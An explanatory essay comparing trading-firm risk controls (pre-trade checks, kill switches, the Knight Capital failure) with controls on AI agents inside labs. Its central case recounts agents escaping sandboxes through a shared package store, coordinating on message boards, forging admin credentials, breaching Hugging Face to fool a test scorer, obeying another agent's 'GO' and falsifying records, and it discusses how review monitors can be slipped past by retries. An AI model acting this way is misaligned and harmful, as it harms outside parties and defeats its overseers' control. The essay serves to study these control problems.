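# What automated trading firms can teach about controlling AI that labs use only internally

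## Companies that run powerful systems only on themselves

An own-account trading firm buys and sells shares, futures, currencies and other instruments with its own money and its own software, and has no outside clients. Many such firms are market makers, which offer all day to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and keep the difference. Others profit from brief mismatches between prices, such as when a stock-index future moves a moment before the shares in the index do. In the Odd Lots podcast episode *How the Speed of a Trade Got Down* (2026), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie estimates that such mismatches are worth single-digit billions of dollars a year, and describes firms whose reaction times have shrunk from thousandths to billionths of a second as they compete to exploit them.

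Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. They have hundreds of millions of customers, but they also use their models for their own coding and research, including some models that no customer can use. In that internal work, a lab is in much the same position as a trading firm, because one company builds the system, runs it and takes the profit. Trading firms and their regulators have spent decades working out how to control such systems, using automatic tests on every order, kill switches that halt a running system at once, and public findings on what went wrong.

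### The path of an order

Suppose a firm's software tracks a share that trades at around 20 dollars. Price data arrives from the venue (the exchange or other marketplace where buy and sell orders meet). The strategy software, which holds the firm's rules or statistical model for when to trade, calculates from the new prices that the share is slightly cheap and generates an order to buy 300 shares at no more than 20.01 dollars each. Nobody at the firm approves that order, though people wrote the strategy, set its parameters in the morning and have a screen open that shows what it is doing.

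Before the order leaves the firm, it passes through pre-trade checks, which are automatic tests that can reject it. QuestDB's *Algorithmic Risk Controls*, a database vendor's glossary entry, lists the usual ones: the order's size and price, the firm's existing position, the rate at which orders are going out, and the capital available to pay for them. The order then goes to the router, the software that picks a venue, splits a large order into smaller ones where that gets a better price, translates each piece into the venue's message format and sends it. The router also tracks how much of the order is unfilled. If the strategy asked for 300 shares and the venue reports a purchase of 200, the router has 100 left to buy.

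The firm needs market access, the technical and legal ability to send orders to a venue. It gets this by joining the venue as a member or by using a broker that is a member. The venue's matching engine pairs the firm's buy order with the lowest-priced sell order already waiting and returns a message reporting the trade. The firm's software updates its position, and the strategy runs again with the new figures. At a fast firm, the whole loop takes far less time than a person needs to read a short word.

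A trade is binding as soon as the orders are matched. Venues can cancel trades made at clearly absurd prices, but only under narrow rules, and a firm that has simply bought too much can't use them. A small fault can therefore do a lot of damage. If a router stops counting completed purchases, for example, it will treat each one as still to be made. At 1,000 orders a second, each for 100 shares at 20 dollars, it buys two million dollars' worth of stock every second. After a minute, the firm owns 120 million dollars' worth of unwanted shares, and its own buying has pushed up the price it paid. Selling them will push the price back down. Meanwhile, other firms' programs have reacted to the burst of orders as if it were news and started trading on it. Someone who spots the problem in thirty seconds and needs five minutes to find the right program to shut off would be quick in most workplaces,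 but is too slow here. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost heavily in 2012 because of a delay of this kind.

Two rulebooks set out most of the controls that firms use against this. The US Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010 as Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers and dealers with market access to run risk controls that stop oversized or erroneous orders before they reach a venue. The European Union's technical standard on algorithmic trading, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 or "RTS 6", tells investment firms that trade by algorithm how to test, limit, monitor and shut down their systems. (Which firms each of them binds is a less simple matter than it looks.)

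### Internal deployment

The equivalent activity at an AI lab is called internal deployment, and the two main papers on it define it differently. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the testing organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", which excludes any model that customers can also use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) deliberately rejects that restriction. It counts a model as internally deployed if the model does privileged tasks inside the lab, meaning tasks that materially shape how the lab researches, builds or operates AI, regardless of who else has access.

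Each definition includes cases that the other excludes. Charnock and colleagues would count a coding model that anyone can rent if it also rewrites the lab's training software, but Stix and colleagues would not. Only Stix and colleagues would count an unreleased model that staff use just to tidy up their slides. The first case matters more, because an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps with little human direction) can damage a training run just as badly if the public has access to the same model. Public access affects how much outsiders have had the chance to learn about the model. Two terms are therefore useful: "internal deployment" for any use of a model inside the company that built it, and "internal-only model" for one that nobody outside can use. Trading software is nearly always internal-only.

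Charnock and colleagues list the privileged tasks as AI research and development, machine-learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure. The labs advertise some of these uses. OpenAI disclosed that its research team used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Anthropic said its Mythos model was widely used inside the company during the later stages of the model's own development, and reported an average fourfold productivity gain among staff using the preview version. Stix and colleagues cited as an early sign that Google was generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI in 2024, but AI now writes most of the new code at the leading labs.

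Mathematics has become the most visible use of unreleased models. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that an Anthropic mathematician had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model contributed to hundreds of other proofs. In these cases, the public received the results without getting access to the models.

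At least two documented cases come close to a lab making money from its own systems as a trading firm does. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, an agent built on its Gemini models, had found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, and that the change recovered on average 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity worldwide. At Google's size that is worth a great deal of money, and no customer had to buy anything. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Alphabet spun out of DeepMind, collected upfront payments from Eli Lilly and Novartis in 2024 for designing molecules with its own models. The drug makers paid for molecules and research, and Isomorphic kept the models. Neither case is quite own-account trading, because the first is a saving and the second involves specialised models and a client who can complain if the molecules are poor.

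The larger return is probably indirect. Stix and colleagues argue that researchers' labour is the scarcest and most valuable in an AI company, so a lab that automates it can build better models, use them to automate more, and pull further ahead of its rivals. By that reasoning, a very capable model may be worth more to its owner when used internally than when sold. They expect companies to gradually reduce outside access for competitive gain, and think some systems may only ever be used inside the company. Trading firms concluded long ago that their strategies are worth more used than sold, because a strategy stops making money once competitors have it. For AI labs this was a forecast in 2025, and they have an obvious reason to keep selling access, since training is expensive and customers help pay for it.

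### How far internal models run ahead

The best measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Anthropic gave the evaluators access to a good deal of confidential material for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), an excitedly written article from a Chinese technology outlet, reproduces the report's scores on AECI, an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. Model 4, the report's name for an unreleased system that finished training in September or October, scored 178.6. Opus 5.5, then the stronger of the two public models in the comparison, scored 174.5, and Mythos 5.1 scored 172.5.

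A four-point lead is hard to interpret without knowing how long Anthropic takes to gain four points, so it is more useful to measure the gap as a delay. In the one case on record, METR (2026) dates its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to September 23, and Anthropic released the model on November 9, so it existed inside the company for at least 47 days before release. METR judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a program can check. The version METR tested appears in the longer assessment as "Model 3 Early", so at least one of the unreleased systems was on its way to customers within days of the report. On this evidence, Anthropic's internal lead in autumn 2026 was between a few weeks and a few months.

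But the same delay now hides more progress. According to the blogger Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also thinks AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. If the central estimate is right, a two-month delay between finishing a model and releasing it now hides roughly as much progress as a four-month delay used to. Outsiders can't easily judge how far to trust the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended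 on them.

Mills's November 24 reporting points to a wider gap that may not close. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI described unreleased models that were "far more powerful" than the public ones and that the companies were struggling to make safe enough to release. Some people in and around both labs were discussing whether to stop releasing frontier models altogether and use them only internally. One idea was to keep the models inside and give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. The sources are anonymous, and alarmed people have more reason than others to call a reporter, so "far more powerful" deserves less weight than METR's scores. Their account of the debate is harder to dismiss because there were so many of them. Reserving frontier models for internal use would also bring a lab considerably closer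 to a trading firm's way of doing business. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," which is the best short objection to treating this as a safety measure.

### The signals that go missing

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) similarly objects that most of the labs' safety policies concentrate on checks before public release. Manufacturers check cars and toys this way, which makes sense because the main danger is to the buyer. But a model used inside a lab can do harm before anyone buys it. It might corrupt research or break out into other companies' computers, as happened when unreleased models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

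A company that sells a product hears about its faults whether or not it wants to. Customers complain, cancel and sue. Independent researchers examine the product and publish what they find, and in some industries a regulator has to approve it first and can order a recall afterwards. A lab that uses a model only internally gets none of this feedback. A firm that trades only for its own account has no customers either, but it has other sources of bad news. Its profit and loss changes by the second, and a bad enough fault shows up there. Every order goes to a venue, which keeps its own record, and every trade has a counterparty with an interest in the outcome. A regulator can reconstruct the day's trading from the venues' records without relying on the firm's own records.

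An AI lab has far fewer such signals. When an agent inserts a subtle flaw into training code, no account shows a loss, and the work may look good for months. There is no counterparty, and the logs belong to the lab. Outsiders get access by invitation. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models. Any company could drop out silently before it had approved the use of its information. METR concluded that the agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, though not to make them hard to shut down. So for each of the trading firms' controls, the question is which missing signal it replaces and whether a lab has anything that could do the same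 job.

Others have already compared trading and AI. In a commentary published by O'Reilly, the technology publisher, a writer draws on a background in trading to advise companies that are adopting AI. The writer warns that machine speed multiplies errors, and that several out-of-control bots can cause a meltdown when they interact. The writer also credits the trading industry with treating every incident as a reason to change the rules, which is somewhat generous because regulators ordered some of those changes. The economist Goldstein (2026), in remarks for a European Central Bank forum, considers the reverse question of how AI agents that make their own decisions will affect markets already full of algorithms. Stix and colleagues looked for lessons in industries that handle dangerous things before any sale, including pathogens, new chemicals, pesticides, experimental aircraft and research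 reactors. They did not include trading, although it has the longest experience with software that acts on its owner's behalf faster than the owner can follow.

*Useful Is Not Governable*, by the blogger meelod, comes closest to the problem of control. It discusses a trading failure in which automated emails had flagged the faulty router, but nobody treated them as alerts. Meelod places the fault between the machine and the institution around it, and argues that once a system takes actions instead of producing text for someone to read, people can no longer govern it by approving each step and have to design the conditions under which it can act at all.

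## Two failures, at Knight Capital and at OpenAI

The trading failure with the unread emails happened on August 1, 2012, at Knight Capital, a broker and market maker in Jersey City that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Knight did some of this trading for customers, so it was not strictly an own-account trading firm. But the faulty software bought and sold shares that no customer had asked for, and Knight had to bear the loss. Most of what outsiders know about that morning comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out its findings. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying them.

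### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

The New York Stock Exchange was due to open a programme for small investors' orders on August 1. To let its customers take part, Knight wrote new code for its router. The code was to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. Knight also reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order. A "yes" had once switched on Power Peg, and now it was meant to switch on the new function instead.

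Knight had broken Power Peg years earlier without noticing. The function originally counted the shares it had traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, if anything switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending orders long after it had bought or sold enough.

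Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody checked it. On the morning of August 1, seven servers had the new code and the eighth still had Power Peg.

The first sign came at 8:01 a.m., as the router handled customer orders for the early trading session. An internal system began sending automatic emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". By the time the market opened at 9:30, it had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight staff. Power Peg was a function that Knight had retired nine years before, so the error should have puzzled anyone who knew the router. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them when they came in, and nobody acted on them.

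When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth received orders with the flag set to "yes", ran Power Peg, and began rapidly sending small orders to the venues. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router.

Senior staff saw almost at once that something was wrong. A large position was building up in an account where Knight put trades that its systems couldn't match to an unfilled order. The account also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so the technology team looked for the fault while the router went on trading.

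In one attempt at a repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. It was reasonable to suspect that code, since it had gone live that morning. But incoming orders still carried the flag, and without the new code, the flag switched on Power Peg on those servers too, which spread the fault from one server to all eight.

Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. By then, 212 customer orders had produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second, for a total of over 397 million shares. Knight now owned about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks that it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of 74 others that it didn't have and would need to buy back. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

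In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume during those 45 minutes and the price moved by more than ten percent. As a result, some other traders got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and others got better ones. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. By then Knight's parent company had merged with Getco, another trading firm.

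### OpenAI, May to early July 2026

OpenAI's failure built up over more than two months, in training runs and tests that no customer could see. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report.

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. Many sandboxes had no internet access. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a program that fetches software packages from the internet and keeps copies. Most of the agents were supposed to work alone, but many shared one Artifactory login and could leave files there for others to find.

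On May 8, an agent in a training run got a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on Google Drive files that the agent couldn't open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package store and failed, but left a file behind. On May 12, an agent in another run couldn't find a file it needed, so it wrote a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own, using the package store as a message board.

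By May 26, agents had found a way through the store to the internet and were using the message board to share what they learned. That day, agents in separate research found six Hugging Face logins exposed on the web and used them to create material on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the later break-in, but it was the same kind of behaviour aimed at the same company. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed several cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

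The model behind most of the later trouble began training on June 11, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI was training the model to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Only a few staff used it, for research, and OpenAI never intended to release it. During training, it had access to the package store and to the messages that earlier agents had left there. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that produced the model, it found that agents had probed the surrounding systems more and more often as the run went on, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication had also become more frequent. Some of these agents had earned rewards for tasks they completed by such means, so the training had taught them to do it again.

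People outside OpenAI also came across its agents. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had used a German wiki as another message board. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI's web addresses came to the site. The researchers who uncovered the episode inferred that OpenAI staff had probably found out and shut the agents down. If the researchers are right, another part of the company had seen agents communicating where they shouldn't, and OpenAI apparently decided not to disclose it.

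The tests that led to the break-in used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must attack a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it puts on customers' models because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and the benchmark's creators think 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be attacked in the intended way.

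On June 26, agents working on these tasks gained administrator rights over the package store. The next day, a Saturday, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package store to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A likely reason is that agents in ExploitGym are supposed to break into things, so signs of a break-in can look like the test working as intended.

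The run continued for another week. Late on July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded the package store and took it down. Responders opened an incident on July 5 and found an administrator account and scripts that the agents had installed. They took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes the agents had used. By July 6 they had a rebuilt version running and had told the store's maker about the flaw. The rebuild also erased the message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. The cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

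### The attack on Hugging Face

The fix failed within a day. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, an agent found a different route through the rebuilt store to the internet. That evening, an agent with an impossible task started a new message board, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. The erased messages no longer mattered much, because OpenAI had trained these agents while the first board was in use.

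The best figures on what happened next are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They counted about 1,200 agents on the main board between July 8 and July 13, which posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the attacking agents ran on the internal-only research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could also use. These counts are estimates, because the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material and caught those agents making mistakes. But the investigators also traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that their records covered the agents behind well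 over 95 percent of the board's relevant activity.

In its first disclosure, OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions, but METR found that the agents were looking for ways to fool the test's scorer. They had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, and concluded from it that the scorer would check how an agent had obtained its flag and disqualify any agent that had cheated. They hoped that private data on Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have handed in the flags they already had, and the attack did not raise their scores.

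On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on July 11, a Saturday, another discovery gave the agents access to data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of them stopped their other work to join in. By the afternoon they were running commands on the servers. They went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Over the weekend they ran code on 41 servers and collected passwords and keys for many of Hugging Face's internal systems. They also copied four private code repositories.

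When the attack began, 533 agents were active on the board, and more than 90 percent of them quickly joined. Many had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that stopped because it had permission to attack the test program but not an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. A few agents refused and stayed out.

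Many of the runs ended early on July 12, and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13. On July 16, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure, reached some internal datasets and taken credentials. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and had reported the break-in to law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible. On July 17, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

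By then, OpenAI's agents were well into an attack on OpenAI itself. On Sunday, July 19, a security tool flagged unusual use of the package store's credentials, and later that day agents gained full control of a research cluster. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had used them. This was how OpenAI learned that the attack had come from its own test. OpenAI (2026) made its part public on July 21.

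### What each company missed

Both companies had recently made a change. Knight's was routine, but a technician carried it out badly. At OpenAI, the important change was the model, which was more persistent than earlier ones and had learned during training to get round obstacles. Nothing in OpenAI's preparations corresponds to Knight's missed server. OpenAI's mistakes, such as the shared login and the impossible tasks, had existed for weeks or longer and had caused no obvious damage until the agents learned to exploit them.

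Leftovers from earlier work made both failures worse. Knight had left a dead function, Power Peg, on its servers for nine years, and could have got rid of it by deleting it. OpenAI's agents had left notes for one another in the package store. OpenAI deleted the notes when it rebuilt the store, but the new model had already trained with access to them.

Each company had also dealt too narrowly with an earlier incident. In October 2011, Knight ran a disaster-recovery test over a weekend, and one of its trading desks was still using the test data to generate prices on Monday morning. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the affected system and added an item to a checklist, but did not check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised Knight for preventing only "the exact problem at hand". The same criticism fits OpenAI's repairs of July 5 and 6.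 Responders closed the routes that the agents had used, then restarted the same tests with agents that were good at finding new routes.

The missed warnings differ more. Knight's 97 emails went to people who had little reason to open them, so nobody knew the company had the information. At OpenAI, people investigated. The responders on June 27 identified the right test and understood much of what the agents were doing, and a different team had seen some of the same behaviour a month earlier. Yet the leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't know about the message board or what it meant that agents were communicating at all. They treated the outage as a security hole in a piece of software, which was correct but incomplete.

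OpenAI may have had an even earlier warning. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives months beforehand, worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The Times saw the messages, but the two employees are the only source for the claim that no new security measures followed. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some of the later warnings "could have" triggered an earlier response, the wording quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In a blog post published the same day, OpenAI wrote that they "should have".

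Knight's staff noticed the failure almost immediately and needed 45 minutes to stop it. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by then nearly eight weeks had passed since its staff first saw the message board. The agents worked fast once they were inside Hugging Face, but people had weeks to act before that, which suggests that speed is not the main danger of automated systems. Knight's mistake appeared in its accounts within minutes as a huge position that nobody could explain, whereas for most of those weeks the agents did OpenAI no harm that it would notice. The exception was the outage of July 4, which took away a service that OpenAI's researchers needed and was the first event to make the company halt the tests and repair anything. The damage at Hugging Face appeared only in Hugging Face's records, and OpenAI linked it to its own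 agents because Hugging Face told it which credentials the attacker had used.

The two failures also differed in who was harmed. Knight bore most of the losses from its own failure, and the traders on the other side gained or lost more or less by luck. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests, but it had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and call in outside investigators. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. It found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. The agents also got into one account on each of four other services. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data, but it lost research time. In late August, according to Axios, it was still pausing some of its work on models and had delayed the release of its next model, Astra.

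The comparison breaks down because the two companies' software behaved differently. Power Peg repeated a single faulty procedure and would have done the same on any morning when an order switched it on. It did not try to reach the market another way once Knight had disconnected the router. OpenAI's agents reacted to the controls around them. They replaced the message board after OpenAI erased it and found a new way out after OpenAI blocked the old one, and some falsified parts of the record of their own actions. A control borrowed from trading therefore has to work against software that may try to get around it, a problem Knight never had. It is also harder to say what would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. At Knight, the SEC identified one simple step that could have averted the whole event, which was having a second person check the servers. Stopping OpenAI's run on June 27 would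 probably have only delayed an attack, because the model, the impossible tasks and the undiscovered flaws in the package store would all have still been there for the next run.

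## Checks before an action takes effect

A pre-trade check between Knight's router and the trading venues could have rejected the faulty orders on August 1 as the router sent them, and kept losses small even if nobody had noticed anything wrong. OpenAI's sandboxes had barriers at their edge for a similar purpose, but the agents got around them.

### What the two rulebooks require

The US Market Access Rule and Article 15 of RTS 6 require much the same checks. The US rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker or dealer to reject any order that would exceed a preset capital limit, has an unreasonable price or size, or looks like a duplicate. The firm must also block orders for securities that it or its customer is not allowed to trade, and let only approved people and accounts use its market access systems.

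The European list appears in *Resilience of Trading Systems*, the chapter of RTS 6 that contains Article 15. It adds a maximum monetary value for each order, as well as a maximum number of shares. It also limits the number of messages, because a program that sends and cancels thousands of orders can clog a venue without buying anything. Another provision, which closely fits the Power Peg case, requires the trading system to switch itself off once a strategy has repeated itself a set number of times, and to stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

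A firm can't exempt an order from these checks because it is small or routine. SEC staff confirm in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that the American checks also cover the prices a market maker quotes all day. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, takes the same view in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is non-binding guidance. The briefing followed a 2024 review of firms' pre-trade checks, prompted by a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022. Most firms had the checks, but they set them up in very different ways, and some setups were weak.

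### One order, eight checks

The order in the earlier example was to buy 300 shares at no more than $20.01 each. Suppose the router has failed to track its purchases, as Knight's did, and has already sent 333 orders like this one at 60 a second. The venue has filled 320 of them, so the firm owns 96,000 shares worth $1,920,000. The other 13 orders, for shares worth $78,000, are still waiting at the venue. The router now generates order 334. The limits below are invented, but a real firm might choose similar ones.

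| Check | The firm's limit | Order 334 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised user | Strategy must be on the approved list | On the list | Pass |
| Restricted securities | Share must not be on the banned list | Not on the list | Pass |
| Price | $19.40 to $20.60, within 3% of the last trade | $20.01 | Pass |
| Size | 5,000 shares | 300 shares | Pass |
| Value | $100,000 | $6,003 | Pass |
| Duplicate | Must differ from the previous order | Previous order was at $20.00 | Pass |
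| Message rate | 200 a second | 60 a second | Pass |
| Capital | $2,000,000 in shares held and orders waiting | $2,004,003 | Reject |

Order 334 passes most of these tests as an ordinary small order. It passes even the duplicate check, because the router adjusts its price by a cent as the market moves. The capital check catches it by adding its value to everything the firm has already bought or offered to buy. If that sum left out the $78,000 of waiting orders, it would be $1,926,003, and the order would go through. RTS 6 similarly requires its limits on price, value, volume and messages to take account of every order as soon as the firm sends it.

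The fault has lasted less than six seconds. The firm still owns 96,000 shares it doesn't want, and the 13 waiting orders may add more. But if the price falls five percent while the firm sells, it loses $96,000, which most trading firms would survive.

A better check would have caught the fault almost at once. When a router splits a "parent" order into "child" orders, ESMA expects the firm to compare the children's total with the parent. The strategy had asked for only 300 shares, so the second order would have failed this check. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate controls at this stage, such as a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.

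### Why the checks belong at the exit

The fault at Knight was in the router. A check before the router would have passed all 212 customer orders, because nothing was wrong with them. To test what the venue will receive, the check has to come after the last piece of software that can split, change or repeat an order.

The check also has to happen before the order reaches the venue. The SEC staff rejected two shortcuts. One was to scramble a bad order so that the venue can't process it, but malformed orders could cause trouble for the venue's systems. The other was to send the order and cancel it immediately, but the venue might match the order before the cancellation arrives.

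The American rule puts these checks under the "direct and exclusive control" of the broker or dealer with market access, so that customers can't loosen them. A customer trading through a broker's connection wants its orders to go through, but the broker may be left with the losses if the customer can't pay. According to the SEC staff, the broker must be able to monitor the checks directly, and no one else, including a sister company, may adjust them during trading. The broker can use software from another company that is independent of the customer, but it must examine the software rather than rely on the developer's assurances. It can also install the checks on the customer's premises, but must then keep verifying that the customer hasn't tampered with them. The rule allows brokers to delegate some regulatory checks, but no financial ones, to a customer that is itself a broker.

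A firm that trades its own money as a member of a venue has no customers to guard against, but it has the same conflict between its traders and its risk managers, which is why firms also restrict who may change a limit. A firm that trades through a broker must also pass the broker's checks. The venue then applies its own tests of price, value and volume, which are set out in *Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, part of the handbook of the FCA, the British financial regulator. ESMA tells firms not to rely on the venue's tests alone. An order may therefore face checks by three organisations, and a mistake at one doesn't disable the others' checks, whereas an AI lab usually runs every check itself.

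### Network limits and credentials

A lab's nearest equivalent to a list of banned securities is a limit on where an agent can connect. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the coding agent Codex by default has no network access and can change files only in the folder it is working on. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described its rules for using Codex inside the company. The agent can connect to internet addresses on an approved list, can't connect to those on a forbidden list, and needs approval for any others. Administrators set the rules and staff can't override them, so the people who want the work done don't control the check.

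The research sandboxes had different rules, which varied from one training run or test to another. They also had a weaker check for authorised users. Computing systems usually do this check with a scoped credential, a login that gives access only to what one task needs. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the full text of RTS 6, requires trading firms to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for every order. The shared login to OpenAI's package store didn't show which agent was responsible for a request.

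The agents that gained administrator rights over the store on June 26 started from this login. OpenAI's technical report explains that an agent first used the login to get a genuine renewal token, a code that a program can exchange for fresh access. The agent submitted the token with a forged administrator's pass. The forgery's signature was invalid, but because of a flaw, the store's software returned a valid pass with the same powers. Narrower credentials would have helped, but they work only if the software checks them correctly. A trading strategy may send an order without permission, but unlike these agents, it won't forge that permission.

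### A second model as reviewer

Agents often have a good reason to go beyond these limits, such as downloading missing software, so Codex can ask for permission. Until April 2026, a person had to answer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can work badly because people approve commands they don't understand, get tired of the requests, or turn the protection off. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command starting with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program it can write.

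OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an alternative of the same name, in which a second AI model makes the decision. The working agent acts freely inside its sandbox but submits a request when it needs to do something outside. The reviewer sees a shortened record of the session and the exact action proposed, but not the agent's private reasoning. It approves or refuses the request and gives its reasons. After a refusal, the agent is told to find a safer approach or ask the user, and not to seek the same result through a workaround. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, end the agent's turn, much as a trading strategy that repeats itself too often is switched off under RTS 6.

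Trębacz and colleagues illustrate OpenAI's internal use with a sample of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. An automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of those refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Without the reviewer, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests.

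OpenAI's reviewer model is less predictable than a pre-trade check. A capital limit that works properly rejects every order above it, but the model judges each request and sometimes gets it wrong. OpenAI tested it on artificial cases in which an overeager agent tried something harmful, such as transferring private data or weakening security, and it refused 90.3 percent of them. It also refused 99.3 percent of cases of the main types in which someone had planted malicious instructions for the agent to read.

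Missing about one request in ten is a bigger problem when an agent keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 9.7 percent chance of approval, an agent with three attempts would succeed about 26 percent of the time. This is only a rough guide because real attempts aren't independent. But the limit on refusals applies to each agent separately, so each of the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face would have had its own three attempts.

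OpenAI ran the ExploitGym tests without auto-review, so no reviewer checked the agents' actions. After the incident, it applied the reviewer to a set of the agents' runs. In what it called preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of these runs.

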